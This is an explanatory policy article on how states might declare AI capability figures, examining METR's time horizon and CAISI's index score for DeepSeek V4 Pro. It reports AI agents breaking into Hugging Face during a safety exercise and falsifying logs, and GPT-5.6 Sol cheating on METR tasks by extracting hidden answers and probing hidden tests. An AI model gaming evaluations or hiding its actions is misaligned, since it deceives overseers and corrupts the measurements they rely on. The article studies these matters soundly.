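# What states could declare about their AI systems: broad capability measures or scores for specific dangers

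## What a state could declare about its AI systems

Confidence-building measures are steps states take to reduce mistrust and miscalculation, often by exchanging information, and they need not limit arms. The term entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to notify one another of major military activities and let others observe them. A declaration is among the simplest of these measures. One government describes its own forces or facilities, and other governments compare the description with what they already know and become more or less worried.

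A state AI declaration would be a government's statement about the AI systems built in its territory, made once or at regular intervals. It could give a measure of the systems' general capability, or their scores on tests for specific dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous action. The United States and China have discussed exchanging testing practices, but no public agreement commits them to exchange scores. Most of the evidence on how such a declaration would work therefore comes from scores that laboratories, independent evaluators and governments have published for other purposes.

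### From tanks to test results

Older measures mostly dealt with things that an inspector could count. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, cites the Vienna Document, a 1990 agreement on security in Europe. Its members exchange military information every year and accept inspections on the ground, and the 1999 version restricts how often a state may hold military activities with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks. A government that sees a neighbour's tanks on the move can check them against the neighbour's declaration, and if the two match, it has a reason not to mobilise.

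Counting tanks works because they are visible, a tank in one army is roughly comparable to a tank in another, and nobody can turn 900 of them into 9,000 in a few days. A trained AI model is a file of numbers. Its owner can copy it onto any suitable computer, so the number of copies on a given day means very little, and two files of the same size can differ enormously in what they can do. People can also use the same file to draft contracts and to look for flaws in a power company's network.

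AI chips are the closest equivalent to the tanks counted in arms control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors counting AI chips in data centres, and checks that no training run exceeds an agreed limit on computing. But Scher and Thiergart consider the size of a training run only sometimes a proxy for risk. They also list progress in algorithms among the core difficulties, since better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing. If the worry is that AI is improving too fast, repeated tests of finished systems track that improvement directly, while a computing limit tracks only one of the inputs. Scher and Thiergart say one reason states might want to evaluate each other's models is to make sure that progress is slow.

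A declared score is a more direct measure of danger, but a test result is much easier to fake than a tank. Readers have to trust that the testers ran the real system and not a weaker stand-in, and that the test measures what its name suggests. If foreign testers take part, each side also has to protect its secrets from the other. To protect those secrets, Scher and Thiergart suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and keep each side's data hidden from the other. They doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also think the science of evaluation is young enough that many important properties may remain impossible to measure even if the engineering works.

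For now, a state's AI declaration would be mostly self-reporting. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. Puscas observes that outsiders can hardly monitor a state's capabilities in that field, and that self-reporting became the cornerstone of the multilateral process.

### Broad measures and hazard scores

A state could declare broad capability measures or scores for specific dangers. A broad capability measure is meant to show how capable a system is across many kinds of task. One example is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Another is a capability index, a single number calculated from a system's results on many tests. The US government has calculated one for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

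A hazard score is a system's result on tests of one dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Developers and governments often compare it with a danger threshold, a predefined level of that ability at which they say stronger protection is needed. The threshold is important to outside readers because a result such as "solved 40% of the tasks" is hard to interpret without some idea of what a system that solved 60% could do in the world.

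Broad capability measures and scores for specific dangers overlap somewhat. A system that can work alone for many hours on software can probably work as long on breaking it, so a broad measure gives some information about specific dangers, and a score for network attack gives some about general skill.

Within either family, a figure can describe a system's capability, its propensity or its safeguards. Capability is what the system can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. Propensity is what the system tends to do when left to its task. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and access limits that stop users from drawing on a dangerous ability the system has. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap between capability and safeguards with a language model that can generate information about nuclear physics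 but refuses to give details of bomb-building. Propensity also differs from capability. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report recounted by the US broadcaster VOA. A capability test can show that agents are able to do this, but not whether they will.

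The three figures can differ widely for the same system, as a hypothetical example shows. Testers switch off a system's refusals and order it to carry out 100 simulated network attacks, and it succeeds in 60. They then give it 100 ordinary office tasks, and in 2 of them it breaks into something without permission. Outsiders try 100 times to get help with an attack from the public version, with every filter in place, and succeed 5 times. A government could truthfully declare 60%, 2% or 5%. The 60% figure is the relevant one for a foreign general, because the government that controls the system can remove the filters at any time. Someone worried about criminals with ordinary accounts should look at the 5% instead, unless the system is an open-weight model. The trained parameters of such a model are public, so anyone can remove the filters, and the 60% figure applies again.

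### What a reader wants to know, and what a state wants to keep

Three questions apply to any score that a state might declare.

One question is how much a rival would learn about the strength that AI systems add to the declaring state's armed forces and intelligence services. This matters because a state may rush its own programme if it overrates a rival, or take risks it would otherwise avoid if it underrates one.

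Other governments may also fear a catastrophe. They may want to know whether a system could help a small group kill very large numbers of people, or could escape its operators' control. Unlike the fear of losing a war to the declaring state, this fear applies to allies as much as to enemies. The declaring state shares it too, which is why some reassurance may be possible even between rivals.

A declaration can also reveal sensitive information. Rivals can learn from a score how far behind they are and where to catch up, and thieves can learn which system is worth stealing. Test materials published with the score can help someone carry out the dangerous activity being tested. States tend to weigh these risks heavily. CSIS's *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* warns that governments may stay out of confidence-building measures on AI to avoid disclosing their capabilities,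 and that, to protect their reputations, they may also hide systems that perform badly.

A score can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose country A declares that its best system succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. Country B declares that its best system, with safeguards off, correctly answered 30 out of 100 questions about rescuing failed virus experiments. B's danger threshold is 50 correct answers.

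B's defence ministry can compare A's figure of 20 hours with its own system's, say 8 hours, and conclude that B is behind in a skill that matters for cyber operations and much else. The comparison is informative but rough, since it leaves out how many copies A can run and whether A's army uses the system at all. B learns almost nothing from the figure about the risk of catastrophe, because 20 hours of work might be a payroll program or a piece of malware, and a nervous reader could well end up more frightened.

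B's declaration is close to useless for judging the military balance, but it does offer real reassurance about one danger if the test is good and the system is B's best. Declaring the score also does B little harm, but only because the score is low. If next year's system gets 70, intelligence services and thieves will learn from the same form that B holds something dangerous. A government that promises to declare a hazard score every year makes that promise before it knows what the later scores will be.

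### What researchers and states have proposed

The idea of exchanging evaluations dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings, which list measures that either companies or governments could adopt: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models and their risks, watermarks and other marks of where content came from, joint exercises, and the sharing of datasets and evaluations.

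Shoker and colleagues knew that states dislike transparency about national capabilities. They answered that research into performance and research into safety are separate, so rivals can cooperate on safety while keeping their performance research to themselves. This is a good argument for sharing test methods, a fairly good one for sharing results on safeguards, and a weaker one for sharing hazard scores. However it is labelled, a score for network attack is safety information to a regulator and performance information to a rival's cyber command.

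At the end of May 2024, UNIDIR gathered delegates from all the UN's regional groups to discuss a list of possible measures. It also surveyed states, asking them to rate measures for acceptability and likely impact on a scale from none to high. The list, which Puscas drew up, includes national AI strategies, talks between armed forces, a code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and the voluntary publication by states of "best practices for AI testing and evaluation" and lessons learned. It does not include any measure under which a state would report how its own systems scored.

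Some delegates worried that AI has no agreed definition and is not one discrete technology. Others replied that states had agreed on measures for outer space without ever defining a space weapon. The reply applies fairly well to declarations, since two governments that cannot agree on what AI is could still agree to run a particular test on their most capable models. Someone would have to keep that test up to date. Puscas reports the complaint that the declaration forms under the Biological Weapons Convention risk falling behind the science, and AI moves faster than biology.

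CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants experts from several states to build shared benchmarks for AI in national security work, including tests of whether a model that advises on foreign policy tends towards escalation. The proposal concerns how models tend to behave more than what they can do. A government might find it easier to publish a low escalation score than a score for cyberattack, because it would have no reason to hide it. But other states would learn little from that score about what the system could do under orders.

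### Where the diplomacy stands

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

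An incident channel is for reporting that something has gone wrong, whereas a declaration describes a system before anything has, but both depend on information from AI companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the two governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Declaring scores raises the same problem, because private companies build most of the leading systems and a government cannot declare a result it has no way to obtain.

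Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November about the coming summit in Shenzhen, said he expected the US and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

States could exchange their testing methods, such as how testers switch off refusals, how long they let a system work, and how they grade the outcome. This is far less sensitive than exchanging scores, which would reveal how particular systems did. Scores are also hard to interpret without the methods. Suppose that a system succeeds at an attack in 20% of attempts, each independent of the others. A state that allows one attempt will report 20%, while a state that allows ten and counts any success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, for the same system.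 Until two governments know how each other's testers work, neither can tell whether their scores differ because their systems do.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks includes this. None of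 these accounts mentions scores or the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had said he expected.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a "pact" on common AI standards by the Manchester summit in November 2027. Burnham is expected to begin with private talks and avoid any substantial move in Miami, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, in which the Greek news site enikos.gr relays a Politico report. The article adds that few people know what form the pact would take.

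## METR's time horizon as a declared figure

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how much AI systems can do on their own. Its time horizon is probably the best-known broad capability measure. It is measured in hours of skilled human work, so officials unfamiliar with benchmarks can see roughly what the number refers to. Repeated measurements also show how fast systems are improving. But the figure is harder to interpret than it looks, and the tests behind it have been becoming too easy for the leading systems.

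### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Another task, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to work out the rules for converting data files from examples and write a program that applies them. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

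METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks that had no timings.

An AI system then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study and six now. It works inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results. A program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score the human professionals achieved.

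METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR chooses h and β so that the curve best fits the system's results. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

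Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the original suite. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

- σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.386.
- At 27 minutes, ln 289 − ln 27 is about 2.371, so β = 1.386 / 2.371, or about 0.585.
- For an eight-hour task, ln 289 − ln 480 is about −0.507. Multiplying by 0.585 gives −0.297, and σ(−0.297) is about 0.43.

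So the model would succeed at about 43% of attempts at eight-hour tasks, even though its horizon was under five hours. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. A reader who took 4 hours 49 minutes as the limit of what the system could do would badly underestimate it, particularly if the worry was a dangerous task that the system only has to complete once.

A system with a 43% chance of success also won't necessarily succeed if it tries often enough. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so extra attempts help only with that last group.

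The choice of success rate can change which system looks stronger. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces values from METR's data file, in which the 50% horizon is about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 6.4 hours for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 80% the order reverses, with about 70 minutes for Claude and 90 for Gemini. The error margins overlap heavily at 80%, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, if the two models had belonged to rival states, each government could have published a real METR figure that put its own model ahead.

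### When systems outgrow the tests

METR can locate the point at which a system fails half the time only if its suite has plenty of tasks that the system fails. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other lengths were estimates. In a progress report a month later, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated".

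METR then tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to the technology site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results on those tasks could change the estimate a lot. METR now warns on its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite.

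A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

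METR's standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

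A government declaring this system could defend a time horizon of either 11 hours or 270 hours, as long as it stated its scoring rule. Neither figure is obviously the right one for a foreign defence ministry. Getting into hidden files doesn't show that a model can do the work it was given, but it does show a skill that a cyber command would value. Counting the attempt as a failure lowers the score and conceals that skill.

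METR looks for cheating by searching the records of each run with automatic tools, and several people then check whatever looks suspicious. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. A government that skipped this review would get a higher horizon, and foreign readers could not tell from the number alone that it had done so.

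METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

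The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A declaration of "one work week" would omit this weakness unless the form had a separate question about it.

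### Comparing figures across years and countries

Regular declarations would need new tasks every year or two to keep ahead of the systems, and new tasks change the results for old systems. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The models themselves were the same. METR's estimates of the pace changed too:

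| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The last column follows from the doubling times. METR had to reuse its older estimates for the models before 2023, which is partly why the top row barely changes. The starting year affects the growth rate far more than the choice of suite does. A state could count from 2019 and declare that its systems improve less than fourfold a year if it wanted to look unthreatening, or count from 2024 and declare seventeenfold if it wanted to impress.

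Equal doublings of the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's 228 tasks with a model that lets difficulty for AI rise unevenly as the time humans need increases. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A country well behind the leaders could declare very rapid growth while its systems move through the easier range, and a rival could mistake that for catching up.

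A time horizon also depends on whose working times it uses. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times could therefore be about half an hour to two hours based on maintainers' times. Two governments would have to time the same kind of people, or agree on one set of timings, before comparing their systems' horizons.

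Differences in test software probably matter less. METR moved from its own testing platform to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and ran five models through the original tasks on both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's fell from 94 to 78, both within wide margins of error. On the enlarged suite, the time horizons of the three models METR compared hardly changed.

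Mistakes in the calculation can matter too. METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Such corrections are routine in research, but if a government lowered a declared figure by that much a few weeks after submitting it, a suspicious rival might well conclude that the new figure was a lie.

An annual declaration would be practical, since a METR evaluation usually takes one to two weeks, including repeated runs and the search for cheating. Sharing the tasks is harder. METR keeps many of them private and uses only computing providers that retain no data, because a developer who obtained the tasks could train a system to pass them. Letting a rival state's laboratory run the full suite would therefore make it unreliable as a test in later years, but without access, other states would have to trust results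 they could not reproduce.

### What the hours show about military strength

There are good reasons to use the time horizon. Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, since early systems score near zero and later ones near 100%. With the time horizon, Kwa and colleagues could put GPT-2, at two seconds, and o3, at 110 minutes, on one scale. METR argued in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, so task length measures something that limits them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. The measure has also reached policymakers. According to Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the METR chart is a key reference for the International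 AI Safety Report.

A rival government could learn something useful from a declared time horizon, because a country whose systems have longer horizons can give them larger pieces of programming, machine-learning research and network security work. All three matter to armed forces and intelligence services. But METR warns against several broader interpretations of the figure.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, but people easily mistake it for the time a system can run unattended. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with a 16-hour horizon might finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. The figure also doesn't grow with the amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many workers could do them at the same time. Military planners may care a great deal about such work.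 If an agent could break into one poorly defended office network, a job that would take a person an hour, a thousand copies could attack a thousand offices at once, and the horizon would be the same as for a single copy.

METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and they do not require working with other people. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth in time horizons but very different absolute levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence of ability in logistics, battlefield planning or drone control.

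Even inside AI companies, real work looks harder than the test suite. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article gives a rate of 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. Both rates are below 50%, on tasks much shorter than a work week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By his calculation, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long.

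Part of the gap Naam describes arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while company researchers know theirs well. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret. But his criticism is still serious for declarations, because an intelligence analyst wants to know what a rival's system can do in a working laboratory or a cyber unit, and the benchmark figure probably overstates that by a large and unknown factor.

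### How far it reassures anyone about catastrophe

Kwa and colleagues cited two dangers as reasons to track autonomy: systems that develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons by themselves, and systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. Both would take long chains of successful steps. A system with a time horizon of a few minutes would be very unlikely to manage either, so a low figure gives some reassurance about loss of control.

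METR reasons similarly about particular models. It tested mainly what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and paid less attention to what it tended to do, because it thinks limited ability is still the more important factor in keeping the risk of a catastrophic loss of control low. METR's staff judged from several kinds of evidence that the model could not fully automate AI research, rather than inferring this directly from the time horizon, which they had just described as unreliable.

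A low time horizon is also weak evidence that a system can't be misused. Someone who wants help with a dangerous biology experiment may need only one good answer to a hard question, and a system can give that answer without being able to work alone for an hour. A long horizon, such as a work week, does not show which danger, if any, a system poses. UK AISI calculates horizons for cyber tasks alone, which ties the figure much more closely to a specific danger.

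### A level, or a rate

A single declared horizon for a model already on sale reveals little, because METR or a foreign government can buy access and measure it. The declaration might be useful to everyone, since METR does not test every leading model and warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record. The figure for an unreleased system is more sensitive because it shows how far a state is ahead of the systems the public can see.

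The rate of improvement can reveal even more. Suppose a state declares a horizon of 20 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a rival should expect about 66 hours a year later. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the rival should expect about 200, and may rush its own programme for fear of being left behind. Rivals can also observe some of the state's chips and data centres. If its systems improve faster than the growth in computing would explain, rivals can infer that it has found better methods or that AI is speeding up the research.

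METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how sensitive evidence about AI capabilities is, even for a private company. METR examined internal data for 11 weeks and found that, on an index of many benchmarks, the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could speed up other developers.

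The published version still disclosed three unreleased models and the months in which Anthropic finished training them, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. Anthropic had earlier published a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that were not yet public. Those models made it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress. That argument was still possible from the public models alone, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

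A state could declare its systems' current time horizon but not how fast it is growing. After two annual declarations, though, anyone could calculate the doubling time, provided the tests stayed comparable. Declaring a range such as "8 to 16 hours" or "over 16 hours" would hide more. METR's result for Mythos Preview is already effectively a range of this kind. The drawback is that once a country's systems are all "over 16 hours", its rivals learn nothing from the next declaration.

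## The US government's index score for DeepSeek V4 Pro

On 1 May 2026 the US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released in late April. CAISI (2026) rated the model's overall ability with a single score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and put it about eight months behind the leading US systems. A state that wanted to declare a capability index for its own systems could copy much of this method, although CAISI was scoring a rival's system.

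An index avoids one of the main burdens of METR's time horizon, which is having to time people on tasks to find out how hard they are. CAISI instead works out difficulty from which AI systems fail which tasks. That makes it easier to cover many subjects, but the result has no unit, so a score of 800 means little by itself.

### How the index separates ability from difficulty

CAISI's method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A raw exam mark depends on both the student's ability and the exam's difficulty, so a student with 90% on an easy exam may be weaker than one with 60% on a hard exam. If many students answer overlapping sets of questions, a statistician can separate ability from difficulty, because a question that strong students often miss is probably hard, and a student who correctly answers questions that most others miss is probably strong.

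CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It assumes that a model's chance of success on a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the same function as in METR's formula. When ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the successes and failures it observed. METR's formula differs mainly in using the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

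Under the formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. One number can therefore describe the gap between them on every task, if the assumption holds.

CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 200-point lead means about three times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 999 ± 27, DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 ± 28, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini 749 ± 46, where the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The last two intervals overlap, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.4 mini may be due to chance.

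GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.16.

- The odds ratio is 10^(460/400), or about 14. Using CAISI's rounded factor of three gives 12.5.
- On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time.
- On a task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time.

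Average scores make this gap look smaller. If a test had two tasks, and DeepSeek solved one 90% of the time and the other 2% of the time, its average would be 46%. With 14 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would solve them 99% and 22% of the time, for an average of about 61%. A reader who saw only the averages would probably not guess that GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds on each task.

CAISI estimated the lag by finding when US models had reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If the US frontier rose from roughly 800 to 1,260 in that time, it gained nearly 60 points a month, so DeepSeek's margin of 28 points corresponds to about two weeks. The choice of tests affects the estimated lag far more.

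### What the single number hides

CAISI ran the nine tests below. The table omits GPT-5.4 mini because its run on the abstract reasoning test had technical problems.

| Domain | Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
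| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek is nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scores less than half as much on the cyber test. It also beats Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, including all three in mathematics, although the index implies that Opus should have about three times DeepSeek's odds of success on every task. Some of those results may be luck, but they suggest that one ability score does not describe both models well.

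The cyber test consists of 285 hard "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice program to recover hidden text. It tests a dangerous ability and makes up a fifth of the index, because CAISI weights its five domains equally. A government that declared this supposedly general score would also be declaring part of its cyber strength.

Equal weighting of domains does not mean equal weighting of tests. Cyber and abstract reasoning have one test each here, so those two tests carry 40% of the weight, while each mathematics test carries under 7%. In a model like CAISI's, systems that attempt the same tasks always rank in the order of their weighted average scores, so simple averages of the percentages show how much the weights matter:

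| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 83 | 71 | 63 |
| Half on cyber, the rest shared equally | 79 | 61 | 51 |
| No cyber, the other four equally | 86 | 77 | 71 |
| Science and mathematics only | 93 | 88 | 89 |

The order is fairly stable. GPT-5.5 comes first every time, and DeepSeek overtakes Opus 4.6 only when science and mathematics get about 90% of the weight. But the gaps between the models are not stable. DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 27 points in the second row and by 4 in the last.

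An index of science and mathematics alone would also suggest a shorter lag, of two months or less, because Opus 4.6 was only about two months older than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state could get that result without faking any tests, by arguing that general ability consists of science and mathematics.

### Two months or eight

CAISI calculated that, on DeepSeek's own published test results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months. DeepSeek estimated a longer lag in its technical paper, placing the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

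In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) traced the large gap in CAISI's index to the cyber challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Florian Brand, who wrote most of the analysis for the AI newsletter Interconnects, objected to each. CAISI gave DeepSeek only some of the cyber challenges and estimated its results on the rest statistically. PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, is CAISI's own private test. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

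CAISI's percentages support his arithmetic, since those three tests account for about 89% of the difference between GPT-5.5's average and DeepSeek's. His complaint about ARC-AGI-2 is weaker, because CAISI scored all the models in its table the same way. The estimated cyber score is more troubling, because that test carries a fifth of the weight and CAISI did not report how many challenges DeepSeek attempted.

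Brand also objects to the test software. CAISI ran the models in a simple loop with a fixed budget, but developers train their models to work in richer tools such as Claude Code. He notes that such simple set-ups make it look impossible to port applications between programming languages, although the developers of Bun, a JavaScript tool, had done so with a million changed lines. Better tools would presumably raise every model's score, but it isn't obvious which country's models would gain more. Brand's co-author, Nathan Lambert, agrees that the benchmarks are imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand does.

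A Chinese official could raise a more political objection by pointing out that a government with a stake in the result chose the tests, ran them and kept one of them secret. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also writes the rules on exporting AI chips to China, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations had already argued that V4's weakness showed the export controls were working. Nothing in CAISI's report suggests that it skewed the results to support that argument.

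CAISI says it fixed its overall set of tests in advance. If so, it did not choose tests after seeing which ones DeepSeek failed. But a foreign government would have to take this on trust unless CAISI published the list beforehand. An agency can also favour its own country's companies by choosing, in advance, subjects in which they are strong.

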